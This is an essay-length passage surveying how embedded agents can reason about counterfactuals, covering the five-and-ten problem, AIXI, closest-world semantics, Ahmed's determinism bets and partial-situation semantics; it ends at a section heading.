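# Counterfactual Reasoning by Embedded Agents with Incomplete Models of the World

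## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

A counterfactual is a statement of the form "if A were true, C would be true". People use counterfactuals to assign blame, to explain accidents and above all to choose, since comparing two acts means comparing what would happen if one did each. An embedded agent is part of its environment, smaller than it, and made of the same kind of stuff. Every person and every robot is one. Such an agent's next act is itself a fact about the world, which the agent can sometimes work out in advance. It must then ask what would happen if it did something it can prove it will not do. Theories of counterfactuals differ on how to answer this question, and some give no answer.

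The usual illustration is the five-and-ten problem, in which a computer program must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. The program knows its own source code and knows that it will receive the bill it takes. It should take the $10. But suppose it has concluded from its code that it will take the $5. To notice the mistake, it would have to work out what it would get by taking the $10, but its conclusion rules out taking the $10. If its method of reasoning then assigns the $10 bill a value of zero, the program takes the $5, which makes its conclusion about itself correct. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use Löb's theorem, a result in logic, to show how a simple agent can reach this position by searching for proofs about its own behaviour.

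People have no trouble taking the $10 instead of the $5. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Demski suggests that this is less reassuring than it looks, because someone who is sure of taking the $10 may have an absurd picture of taking the $5 ("I would have to be blind"). That does no harm when the $5 is the worse option, but a formal agent can have an equally absurd picture of taking the $10.

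### Inside and outside the environment

Demski and Garrabrant explain the difficulty through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, so he may be unsure which one it is, but he knows what each would do with any given input. He does not appear in the game and doesn't need to think about himself. To work out what would happen if he pressed the left button, he feeds "left" into the function and reads off the result. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She has no function to feed her actions into, only the environment itself, which contains her and in which she takes exactly one action.

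Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, formalizes an agent like Alexei. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and gives a program of length n a weight of 2 to the power of minus n, so that simple environments count for more. It calculates the rewards each program would return for each possible sequence of actions, and picks the action with the highest weighted total. The actions are inputs, as Alexei's button presses are. No computer could run AIXI, but every environment it considers is computable, so none of them contains AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

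*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) distinguishes a model of the environment, which predicts observations given actions, from a joint model, which predicts actions and observations together without any outside input. A joint model gives the probability of each complete history of what the agent does and sees. It describes Emmy more accurately, but it doesn't take an action as input, so using it to answer a "what if" question requires a further step.

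That step looks trivial only from the outside, where anyone describing the five-and-ten problem can say what each bill is worth. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever poses the problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. Emmy cannot observe the function that relates her actions to outcomes.

### Certainty about one's own act

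The simplest way to get a "what if" out of a joint model is to condition on the act. Let A be "the agent takes the $10" and B be "the agent ends up with $10". The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A).

If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, then P(A) is 0. P(B and A) cannot be larger than P(A), so it is also 0. The formula then gives 0/0, which leaves the value of taking the $10 undefined. Ordinary probability theory makes this hard to avoid, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a deterministic program does with a given input is a logical truth. An ideal Bayesian reasoner that knows its own code and input is therefore certain what it will do.

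An obvious fix is to keep every probability above zero, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does. Its agent spreads its belief over "universes", each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. This mixture yields a self-model, which predicts the next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next observation given the history and an action. To evaluate a policy, the agent replaces the self-model with that policy and leaves the environment model unchanged. The environment model would be undefined after an action with zero probability, so the paper assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that every finite history has positive probability. Adding one universe in which everything is uniformly random is enough to satisfy this assumption. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses a different prior to avoid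 the same problem, but leaves open what happens when learning brings an action's probability very close to zero.

That open problem is serious because an expected value can be well defined and still be the wrong one to use. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. In the case of the two bills, suppose a cosmic ray damages the agent's circuits once in a million runs. Undamaged, the agent always takes the $5; damaged, it always takes the $10 and then needs repairs costing $8. Given that it takes the $10, it is certainly damaged, so the calculation values the $10 bill at $2 and favors the $5 bill. This is statistically correct for this agent but useless for choosing between the bills, because the damage causes the repair bill and taking the $10 does not. An agent that relies on the calculation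 will almost never see evidence against it.

The agent could instead try each action from time to time, at moments it cannot predict, so that its estimates rest on real trials. Demski and Garrabrant think this often helps when similar choices recur, but they give a case where it misleads. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random, one-off theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but a consistent disposition to steal would be visible in the code, and the applicant would not be hired. Trying a random theft therefore wouldn't show the applicant the consequences of having that disposition. Some experiments also cannot be undone. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant mentions an agent that explores by shutting itself off.

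Treating actions like any other data can also interfere with learning. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that predicts actions and observations together, and place it in an environment that only echoes each action back as a reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability the agent gives to the correct echoes falls to zero. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem. The result is limited because the sequences that cause the failure are uncomputable, and nobody knows whether the agent's choices would ever produce one. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one also restores learning in deterministic environments.

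### Worlds, situations and unsettled facts

Philosophers write A > C for the counterfactual "if A were the case, C would be the case". Despite the name, A need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of arguing that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now.

A total world is a complete and consistent way things could be. It settles every question, including which bill the agent takes, what the weather is in Lima and what every program outputs. The standard theory of counterfactuals uses total worlds. As formulated in *Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?*, a critique of the philosopher Kit Fine's alternative, the theory holds that A > C is true if C holds in the closest worlds where A holds, though the definition of "closest" is complicated.

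A situation settles some questions and leaves others open. For example, the situation of the agent holding the $10 bill settles which bill the agent has but not what the weather is in Lima. Fine calls situations states. One can accept both worlds and situations, and *Counterfactual Worlds* (Brast-McKie, 2025) defines possible worlds in terms of states and their parts instead of taking worlds as basic. The dispute that matters for an embedded agent is whether it should consult worlds or situations when it evaluates A > C.

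Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. An agent can have the full text of a program and all the rules of arithmetic and still not know what the program prints, because running it would take a week. A reasoner can express uncertainty about rain in Lima by spreading probability over total worlds, since it rains there in some of them and not in others. But the program prints the same thing in every total world, so this method cannot represent uncertainty about its output. Any agent with limited time to compute will have this kind of uncertainty.

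### Three things an agent might suppose

"If I took the $10" can express more than one supposition. The agent might be supposing only that its gripper closes on the $10 bill, perhaps because of a motor fault, while its program stays the same. Or it might be supposing that its program outputs "take the $10", which would also affect anything else that runs or predicts the same program. An agent can also suppose a mathematical claim unrelated to its choice, for instance that a certain composite number is prime.

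A claim about a program's output is partly a mathematical claim. If a deterministic program returns 5, then "this program returns 10" is false in the same way that "7 + 5 = 13" is false. But unlike the sum, the program's output is something the agent is still deciding.

Soares and Fallenstein use a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic programs to show that the better choice can depend on whether an agent considers changing its physical act or its program's output. If both programs cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. When a player considers changing only its own act, and the other player cooperates with some fixed probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so defecting is better whatever p is. When the player considers changing the program's output, both players' acts change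 together, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should decide by considering changes to the output. They acknowledge that many decision theorists disagree and defend defection even against a perfect copy. Part of that disagreement is about whether to consider changes to the act or to the output, so a theory of counterfactuals must distinguish the two to describe it.

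### Four tests

An embedded agent needs four things from a theory of counterfactuals. First, the theory must pass the own-action test, which requires it to give a sensible value to an act that the agent can prove it will not take. In the five-and-ten problem, the right values are $5 and $10, whichever bill the agent expects to take. Conditioning fails this test when it returns 0/0 or when it returns $2 because of the cosmic ray.

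Another test concerns logical facts. A false logical supposition must not imply everything, as it does in classical logic. Suppose the program returns 5, and add the assumption that it returns 10. Then 5 = 10, and subtracting 5 from each side and dividing by 5 gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by a million gives 0 = 1,000,000, so an agent that would get nothing would also get a million dollars. Standard theories based on total worlds have the same problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if A is true in no possible world, then any C holds trivially in all of the closest A-worlds, because there are none. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" therefore comes out true. Some philosophers accept this and explain why the sentence only seems false. But an agent cannot rank its options if every option would lead to every outcome.

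The copies test checks whether a theory changes the right things along with the act, and nothing more. Garrabrant describes a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent has a twin with the same code facing the same choice, and both get nothing if they choose differently. A theory that holds the twin's choice fixed at $5 assigns the $10 bill a value of zero, while a theory that changes the twin's choice along with the agent's assigns it a value of $10.

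A theory can just as easily let too many facts vary with the agent's choice. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher demands $100 million exactly when either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. Once the demand arrives, conditioning favours paying, since paying implies that there is no scandal and the agent loses only $100 million, while refusing implies a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, an agent whose program pays has an expected loss of about $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for one whose program refuses. To handle this case correctly, a theory has to let the researcher's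 prediction vary with the agent's program while holding fixed whether there is a scandal.

The last test is whether the agent's model fits inside the agent and the agent can learn it. A perfectly detailed model of the environment would include a perfectly detailed model of the agent, which would already be as big as the agent. An embedded agent therefore cannot consider the true hypothesis in full detail. Demski and Garrabrant note that, as a result, its beliefs may oscillate forever and its estimates of statistics such as an average may be arbitrarily bad. Meulemans et al. and Wyeth avoid part of the problem by using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Their agents can then model other agents as powerful as themselves, but only with unlimited computing power, so they fail the test. Wyeth deliberately leaves out resource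 limits, arguing that a full theory of agents with bounded resources would come close to a theory of how to design superintelligence.

Theories that use total worlds start at a disadvantage on two of these tests. A total world is far too detailed for any agent inside it to represent fully, and no total world makes a false mathematical claim true. A partial situation can be small, and it might include such a claim without including everything that follows from it in classical logic. But a situation that settles only that the agent holds the $10 bill contains no information about what the agent's twin is holding, so the theory needs another way to fill in the missing facts. Do theories that use partial situations pass more of the four tests than theories that use total worlds, and if so, how much of that advantage is due to the incompleteness?

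## The closest possible world and its limits

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) gave the theory of closest worlds its standard forms. Both treat a proposition as the set of worlds where it is true, so let [A] be the set of worlds where the sentence A is true. A selection function f takes a world w and a proposition p, and returns the p-worlds most similar to w. Then

A > C is true at w exactly when f(w, [A]) is a subset of [C].

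The counterfactual "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in all the closest A-worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that Stalnaker and Lewis both place on f, the function that selects the closest p-worlds to a world w. It must return only worlds where p is true (success). If p is true at w, it must return w alone (strong centering). And if every closest p-world is a q-world and every closest q-world is a p-world, then p and q must have the same closest worlds. Stalnaker also requires f to return at most one world, but Lewis does not.

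Four worlds are enough to show how this works in the five-and-ten problem.

| World | Bill taken | The $10 bill | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 (actual) | $5 | genuine | $5 |
| w1 | $10 | genuine | $10 |
| w2 | $10 | counterfeit | $0 |
| w3 | neither | genuine | $0 |

The agent takes the $10 in w1 and w2, but w1 is closer to w0 because the bill is unchanged. So f returns w1, and "if the agent took the $10, it would get $10" is true. If the antecedent becomes "the agent took the $10 and the bill was counterfeit", f returns w2 and the consequent is false. Adding a condition to the antecedent can therefore change whether the counterfactual is true, as it does in ordinary speech.

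Suppose that a machine prints the $10 bill only on request, and randomly prints either a genuine bill or a fake. Then w1 and w2 are equally close. On Lewis's account, "the agent would get $10" and "the agent would not get $10" are both false. Stalnaker's function has to return one of the two worlds, so on his account one of these counterfactuals is true.

Lewis also denied that there is always a closest world. For example, if a line is under an inch long, there is no closest world where it is longer than an inch, because for any length over an inch there is a shorter one that is still over an inch. His official definition therefore makes A > C true if some world with both A and C is closer than every world with A but not C, or if there is no world with A.

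None of these conditions makes w1 closer than w2. Lewis at first relied on ordinary overall similarity, but Kit Fine raised the case of Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button. A world where he presses it and a fault stops the missiles is far more like the actual world than one where cities burn, yet people judge that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. In 1979 Lewis replaced overall similarity with ranked criteria: avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature comes first, then matching the actual facts perfectly over as much of space and time as possible, then avoiding small, local violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the closest worlds where someone acts differently match the actual world until shortly before the act. A "small miracle", such as one extra neuron firing, then brings the act about, and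 the laws hold from then on.

### Equivalence, impossibility and certainty

Three consequences follow for any choice of f. One is Substitution, the rule that logically equivalent sentences can replace each other in a counterfactual. If A and B are logically equivalent, they are true in the same worlds, and [A] = [B]. Then f(w, [A]) = f(w, [B]), so A > C has the same truth value as B > C.

Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang tested Substitution with a light that is on when two switches are both up or both down. Both are up now. "If switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" seems true. But it does not seem true that the light would be off if the switches were not both up, since both might be down. The two antecedents are true in exactly the same worlds, so any selection function gives the same result for both. Kit Fine also rejects Substitution, and builds his theory on states instead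 of worlds.

The next consequence is that every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent is true. If A is true in no world, [A] is the empty set. By the success condition, f can return only members of [A], so it returns the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every set, including [C] and [not-C], so A > C and A > not-C are both true.

This ruins the usual formula for choosing. In the simplest causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what would happen if one did them, the value of an act is

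U(A) = the sum, over outcomes O, of Cr(A > O) × V(O),

where Cr is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, and V is the value of the outcome. Suppose the possible outcomes are $0, $5 and $10, and the program in fact returns 5. If A is "the program returns 10", then A > O is true in every world for each outcome, so each gets a credence of 1. The sum is $15, which is more than the agent could possibly receive. Add a possible loss of $1 million and it becomes minus $999,985. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, points out that the formula assumes the agent is certain that exactly one outcome holds in the closest A-worlds. That assumption fails here, so strictly speaking the program's other output has no value at all.

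The last consequence is logical omniscience. An agent that spreads its credence over possible worlds assigns credence 1 to the set of all worlds, so it also assigns credence 1 to every logical truth, since logical truths are true in all of them. More generally, if A entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so B gets at least as much credence as A. An agent that is 99% sure of a program's text and of how the computer runs it must be at least 99% sure of the correct output, even if the program would take a week to run.

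### Acting otherwise in a deterministic world

Supposing that the gripper closes on the $10 bill is different from supposing that the program returns 10. The gripper closing on the bill contradicts no law of logic, so it happens in some possible worlds even if the agent's code and circuits ensure that it never happens in the actual world. But if the laws of nature are deterministic, something else in those worlds has to differ too.

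Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* explains why. Suppose the agent takes the $5. It seems true that if it had taken the $10, no law of nature would have been broken. It also seems true that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same, since nobody's choice influences them. But if the laws are deterministic, the same laws and initial conditions produce the same history, in which the agent takes the $5. No world in which the agent takes the $10 can have both, so a theory of total worlds must reject one of the two statements. Lewis accepts a small miracle. Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws and accepts that the past would have been slightly different at a microscopic level, all the way back to the beginning.

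This makes no difference to an agent choosing between two bills, because the $10 bill is worth $10 either way. The philosopher Arif Ahmed found bets where it does make a difference. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie is certain that determinism is true and must raise or lower her hand. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand.

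| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lower | wins $1 | loses $10 |

On Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds where she raises her hand and the closest worlds where she lowers it share the same distant past, so P has the same truth value in both. If her credence in P is q, the expected value of raising is 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1, and the expected value of lowering is q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10. Raising is therefore better by $9 whatever q is. Yet anyone who raises a hand loses $1, because the past did not determine that they would lower it, and anyone who lowers a hand wins $1. Ahmed presented the case to people in philosophy seminars and pubs, and all of them preferred to lower.

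Dorr's closest worlds fix this case. If Suzie had raised her hand, the past would have been different and P would have been false, so raising it is worth minus $1. But this approach fails in another case that Gallow describes, adapted from Ahmed. The agent is certain that the initial conditions of the universe were c. Bet a pays $10 if they were c and nothing otherwise, while bet b pays $1 if they were c and $11 otherwise. The agent should obviously take a. But if choosing differently would have meant different initial conditions, an agent that takes a would have won $11 with b, and an agent that takes b would have won nothing with a. Bet b looks $1 better in both cases. Lewis's theory gives the same wrong answer if the bets are on "there are no miracles" instead of "the initial conditions were c".

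Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no choice of closest worlds can hold both the past and the laws fixed. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, and let H be the proposition that the state of the world in 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent raises its hand. On the supposition that the agent raises its hand, D can be true only if H is true, so D is at most as probable as H. On the supposition that it doesn't, D can be true only if H is false, so D is at most as probable as not-H. If neither supposition changes the probability of D or H, then P(D) is at most P(H) and also at most 1 − P(H), so P(D) is at most 1/2. An agent that is 90% confident in these laws therefore cannot treat both the laws and the past as independent of its act. The proof applies to every theory that values an act by the agent's probabilities on the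 supposition that it performs the act.

Some philosophers reply that these are not real decisions. According to Kment, James Joyce holds that an agent whose act is already determined does not really face a choice. In his paper on bets about the laws, *Causal Decision Theory* (2013), Ahmed argues that the only way to defend the theory entails incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely in a deterministic world. That view would be awkward for a deterministic program that still has to pick a bill. Even incompatibilism might not be enough, because Ahmed has a version of the case in which the laws fix only chances. In that version, raising has a 20% chance of winning $3 and otherwise loses $1, while lowering has an 80% chance of winning $1 and otherwise loses $3. Raising loses 20 cents on average and lowering gains 20 cents, but causal decision theory still recommends raising.

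### Leaving the past and the laws open

A situation in which the agent holds the $10 bill need not specify whether a miracle occurred or the past was different. Gallow's own solution also relies on leaving such details unspecified. He models the bet on miracles with variables for which bet the agent takes, whether there is a miracle, and how much the agent wins. To find out what bet b would have paid, he changes the first variable, keeps "no miracle" fixed, and gets $1. A separate model treats the initial conditions in the same way. In both models, bet a pays $10 and bet b pays $1, which is correct.

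No single model can contain the act, the laws and the initial conditions, because Gallow requires a model's variables to be able to take any combination of values, and unbroken laws together with the actual initial conditions rule out every act but one. So he accepts that the laws would have been unbroken and that the initial conditions would have been the same, without inferring that both would have been true together. He can do this because a model, unlike a possible world, is only a partial description. The standard theory has to make the inference, because if each statement holds throughout a set of worlds, so does their conjunction.

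The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a drawback of Gallow's theory in a blog post, *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Suppose an agent is offered a bet in which it wins $1 if there are no miracles and loses $1 if there are. The theory recommends accepting this bet, and also accepting the same bet on the initial conditions. But it gives no recommendation about a single bet that combines the two, because no permitted model covers it.

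Schwarz also shows that the choice of partial description can produce absurd results. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, 1 leads to a history in which a certain event happened and the agent does not bet against its having happened, while 0 leads to a history in which it never happened and the agent does bet against it. A model that includes the initial conditions and the general form of the laws but omits the number is correct by Gallow's criteria, because all combinations of its variables are possible. This model implies that if the agent had bet against the event's having happened, it would never have happened.

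Ahmed's original bet raises a further difficulty for partial situations. If a situation includes Suzie raising her hand but settles nothing about the past, it does not determine what she wins, so the theory has to add either P or its negation. If it adds whichever is actually true, it treats P as fixed and recommends raising, as Lewis's theory does. To get the right answer, it has to make P depend on what she does. In Gallow's bet on c, however, the initial conditions have to stay the same. Leaving the past open does not determine which of these to do, so the theory needs a separate rule for filling in the gaps. Elga's proof also applies to a small model that contains H and D and assigns them probabilities, because the proof uses only the four combinations of those propositions.

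Kment proposes such a rule and keeps total worlds. When evaluating an act, the agent should hold fixed everything it is certain its decision does not causally affect, and assume that the act is compatible with all of these facts. Determinism links Suzie's act to P, and she cannot influence that link. Under this rule, if she raised her hand, P would be false and she would lose $1, and if she lowered it, P would be true and she would win $1.

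The rule can recommend betting against something the agent believes. In another of Kment's examples, the agent must assert or deny a deterministic theory L and cares only about speaking the truth. It is 60% confident that L is true and determines that it will deny L, 10% confident that L is true and determines that it will assert L, and 30% confident that L is false and both acts are open. Asserting L is compatible only with the last two possibilities, and given those, the probability that L is true is 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. Denying L is compatible only with the first and last, and given those, the probability that L is false is 0.3/0.9, or 1/3. So the agent should deny L, even though it is 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because it would be pointless to count on possibilities that the act itself rules out.

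A more serious drawback for an embedded agent is that, as Kment proves, his rule gives the same values as conditioning on the act if the agent is certain that facts beyond its influence determine its act. A program that knows it is deterministic is in this position. Once it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability that taking the $10 is compatible with the unaffected facts is 0, and the value of the $10 is again undefined. If the program takes the $10 only when a cosmic ray has damaged it, the rule assigns the $10 bill a value of $2. Under the rule, it also pays the researcher in the scandal case, as it does under conditioning.

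The rule's advice can also change abruptly. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a clear box containing $1,000. An oracle that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would leave the clear one. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the money is there. If it believes that the past fixes its choice with a chance of 99.99%, then under Kment's rule taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If it becomes certain that the past determines its choice, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Kment accepts this jump because certainty about determinism changes which possibilities are compatible with each act.

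In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson instead blame the standard semantics, on which deterministic laws are "modally fragile", meaning that they would be different if anyone acted differently. One of their two remedies is to add impossible worlds, in which the agent acts otherwise although neither the past nor the laws have changed. Kment agrees that this corrects the bet on the laws but notes that it does not correct Suzie's bet. Keeping both the past and the laws fixed also keeps P fixed, so raising still looks $9 better. Where this remedy works, it works because it allows inconsistency. It does not need incompleteness, since an impossible world can settle every question.

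### How far worlds can be defended

Bets on the distant past are rare, and Lewis's theory, which uses total worlds, passes the own-action test for ordinary physical acts. Even if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, f still returns a world in which its gripper closes on the $10 and it gets $10. Conditioning gives 0/0 here because it uses only worlds to which the agent already gives some credence. In the cosmic ray case, the theory uses the smallest change that would move the gripper, so the $10 bill is worth $10 as long as that change is not itself a damaging particle.

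It also agrees with causal modeling, a method scientists use widely. A causal model describes a system with equations. In one example, a forest fire starts if there is lightning or someone drops a match. To find out what would happen without lightning, we set the lightning variable to zero and solve the equations again. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2018) shows how to convert any causal model without feedback loops into a structure of closest worlds that makes the same counterfactuals true. The result covers antecedents that set variables to particular values, but not those containing "or". It does not extend to all models with loops, even when their equations have exactly one solution.

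The copies test is harder. Suppose the agent and its twin both take the $5. The closest world where this agent's gripper moves differently contains one local miracle, and the twin still takes the $5, so the choices don't match and the $10 bill is worth zero. To make the twin's choice change too, we could suppose that their shared program returns 10. But no possible world makes that true, so every consequence follows trivially and the theory gives no useful answer. An agent using the theory does refuse the researcher's demand, because the theory holds the scandal fixed, but the theory also holds the prediction fixed.

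Defenders can appeal to Leonard Savage on the question of size. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) is the classic account of choice under uncertainty. Savage thought it ridiculous to expect anyone to plan a whole life in full detail before acting, and his theory has people reason about "small worlds" that ignore most distinctions. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that might be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With two possible states of the egg and three acts, the table of outcomes has six entries, which any agent could store. Each state is a huge set of total worlds, but the cook never needs to list them.

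This defence meets much of the demand that a model fit inside the agent, and it shows that small models are not unique to theories of partial situations. But the agent must still learn which distinctions it can safely ignore. Savage admitted that a small world could give different probabilities from the larger one it simplifies, and that he had no practical test for detecting this. Small worlds also don't help with logical facts, because grouping total worlds into sets cannot produce a set in which a false mathematical claim is true. They don't help with copies either. Savage treats an act as a function from states to consequences, so the agent stands outside the states it considers, and if the twin's choice is part of the state, that choice stays the same whatever the agent does.

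In *Inquiry* (1984), Stalnaker answered the objection that modeling belief with possible worlds makes every agent logically omniscient. On his view there is only one necessary proposition, the set of all worlds, and everyone believes it. Someone who doesn't know a theorem doesn't know that a certain sentence expresses that proposition. This fact about language is contingent, since people could have used the words differently. An agent can therefore be 50% confident that the sentence "this program returns 10" is true without giving credence to any impossible world.

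Hartry Field objected that an agent may know the meaning of every symbol and every rule for combining them, and still not know whether a long sentence is true. What the sentence expresses follows logically from those rules, so an agent that knows the rules should also be certain of what it expresses. A computer that stores a program and the complete rules for running it is in this position. Stalnaker answered that an agent can hold its beliefs in separate compartments. One might contain the text of the program and another the rules, and the agent may never have combined them. Each compartment is a set of worlds that leaves open a question that the two together would settle, so the defence itself depends on a kind of incompleteness.

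It also explains only the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent asks what would be true if 91 were prime. The closest world in which the sentence "91 is prime" is true is one where a word means something different, and in that world 91 coins still make seven rows of thirteen.

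## What it means for a situation to be partial

The number 91 is not prime in any possible world. But a situation doesn't have to settle every question, so perhaps one could settle that 91 is prime and leave open how many rows 91 coins would make. Whether such a situation exists depends on what a situation is, and philosophers, linguists and logicians have developed at least four answers. All four allow a sentence to be neither true nor false in a situation. They differ on whether truth persists, meaning that a sentence true in a situation stays true in every larger one. Only some allow impossible situations, which are not part of any possible world.

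### Four notions

Jon Barwise and John Perry brought situations into the study of language in the early 1980s. *Situations in Natural Language Semantics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses one of Barwise's examples, "Beryl saw Meryl feed the animals". On Barwise's analysis, Beryl saw a situation that makes it true that Meryl fed the animals but need not determine whether other claims are true.

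Later versions of the theory divide the content of a situation into units of information called infons. An infon consists of a relation, the things it relates, and a polarity of yes or no. For example, <<holding, agent, $10 bill; yes>> is the information that the agent is holding the $10 bill. A situation that covers only the agent's gripper can support this infon. It supports neither <<raining, Lima; yes>> nor <<raining, Lima; no>>, so "it is raining in Lima" is neither true nor false in that situation. Constraints, such as "smoke means fire", link one type of situation to another. An agent that knows this constraint can see smoke and infer a fire without modeling the rest of the world.

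For Barwise and Perry, a statement that is true of a situation is not always true of a larger situation that contains it. In one of their examples, a researcher looks around a sleep lab to check on the assistants and says "No one is asleep". This is true of the situation that contains only the assistants, but false of the whole room, where the experimental subjects are sleeping. A situation that is a piece of reality cannot support contradictory infons. But the theory also covers informational situations, such as the contents of a database, which can contain errors. The form of an infon does not prevent a database from containing a false sum, or both an infon and its opposite.

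*An Investigation of the Lumps of Thought* (Kratzer 1989) treats situations as parts of possible worlds. Each situation is part of exactly one world, and a world is a situation that is not part of any other, so no situation is impossible. But a sentence and its negation can both fail to be true in a situation. In one of Kratzer's examples, a newspaper is lying on the kitchen table. In the part of the world that contains only the sink, "A paper is lying on a table" is not true, and neither is "There isn't a paper lying on a table". The second sentence would stop being true once the situation grew to include the table, and Kratzer holds that whatever a sentence expresses is persistent, meaning that if it is true in a situation, it stays true in any larger one. She resolves an apparent counterexample, "Every tree is laden with apples", which could be true of her orchard and false of Massachusetts,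 by arguing that the context makes it mean "every tree in my orchard". It is then true only in situations that contain all of the orchard's trees.

Lloyd Humberstone's possibilities (1981) are partial in a different way. A situation in Kratzer's theory is small, but the one world it belongs to settles everything around it. A possibility leaves its surroundings open. One possibility refines another if it settles everything the other settles, in the same way, and perhaps settles more. Take records of coin tosses. "Heads, tails" has the refinements "heads, tails, heads" and "heads, tails, tails". Each of these has further refinements, and so on forever, so no record is a complete world. Holliday (2024), in *Possibility Semantics*, derives the theory from a few axioms, including these two:

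- x settles P as true exactly when no refinement of x settles P as false.
- x settles P as false exactly when no refinement of x settles P as true.

A record of two coin tosses has gaps because it leaves the result of the third open. It settles that the third toss will be heads or tails, but not which. Whatever is true in a situation stays true in its refinements, by the definition of refinement. Humberstone, quoted in *Algebraic Semantics for Relative Truth, Awareness, and Possibility* (2019), explains that making a possibility more specific "should not reverse truth values, but only reduce indeterminacies".

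A possibility leaves open only what could really go either way. No possibility settles that 91 is prime, so by the second axiom every possibility settles that it is not, including the record of two coin tosses. *A Semi-Constructive Approach to the Hyperreal Line* (2022) says that such partial states are as informative as they could be, and that this separates them from the information states in Saul Kripke's semantics for intuitionistic logic, a logic in which truth requires something like a proof. A Kripke state can leave a claim open even though no further information would refute it. The gain from possibilities also depends on having infinitely many of them. *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic* (2025) shows that any finite structure of Humberstone's possibilities is equivalent, for sentences about necessity and possibility, to a structure of ordinary worlds.

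In Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, states form a set ordered by parthood. Any collection of states has a fusion, which is the smallest state that has all of them as parts. In an example from Jago's *Truthmaker Semantics in Linguistics*, the state of Anna's knitting makes "Anna is knitting" true and "Anna is doing nothing" false, and leaves open what Lily is doing. This state is an exact verifier of "Anna is knitting" because it makes the sentence true and is wholly relevant to it. Its fusion with the state of Lily's sleeping is not an exact verifier, because Lily's sleeping is irrelevant to the sentence. Exact verification therefore does not always persist when a state is extended. Inexact verification does, because an inexact verifier is any state that has an exact verifier as a part. Champollion's *Truthmaker Semantics and Natural Language Semantics* identifies this as the main difference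 between truthmaker semantics and situation semantics, which takes the inexact relation as basic.

Fine's theory usually includes impossible states, because it requires every fusion to exist. Take three states of a computer:

- It contains a certain program, which returns 5.
- It runs whatever program it contains correctly.
- It prints 10.

Any two of these can occur together. The computer could contain the program and print 10 because of a fault, or run correctly and print 10 because it contains a different program. The three cannot all occur together, but their fusion still exists as an impossible state. Champollion notes that some versions of the theory leave impossible states out. In this theory, a possible world is a possible state that is not part of any larger possible state.

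| Notion | Can a sentence lack a truth value? | Does truth persist? | Are there impossible ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barwise and Perry's situations | Yes | Not always | Only as mistaken information |
| Kratzer's parts of worlds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Humberstone's possibilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fine's states | Yes | Inexact truth does, exact truth does not | In most versions |

### How lumping changes a counterfactual

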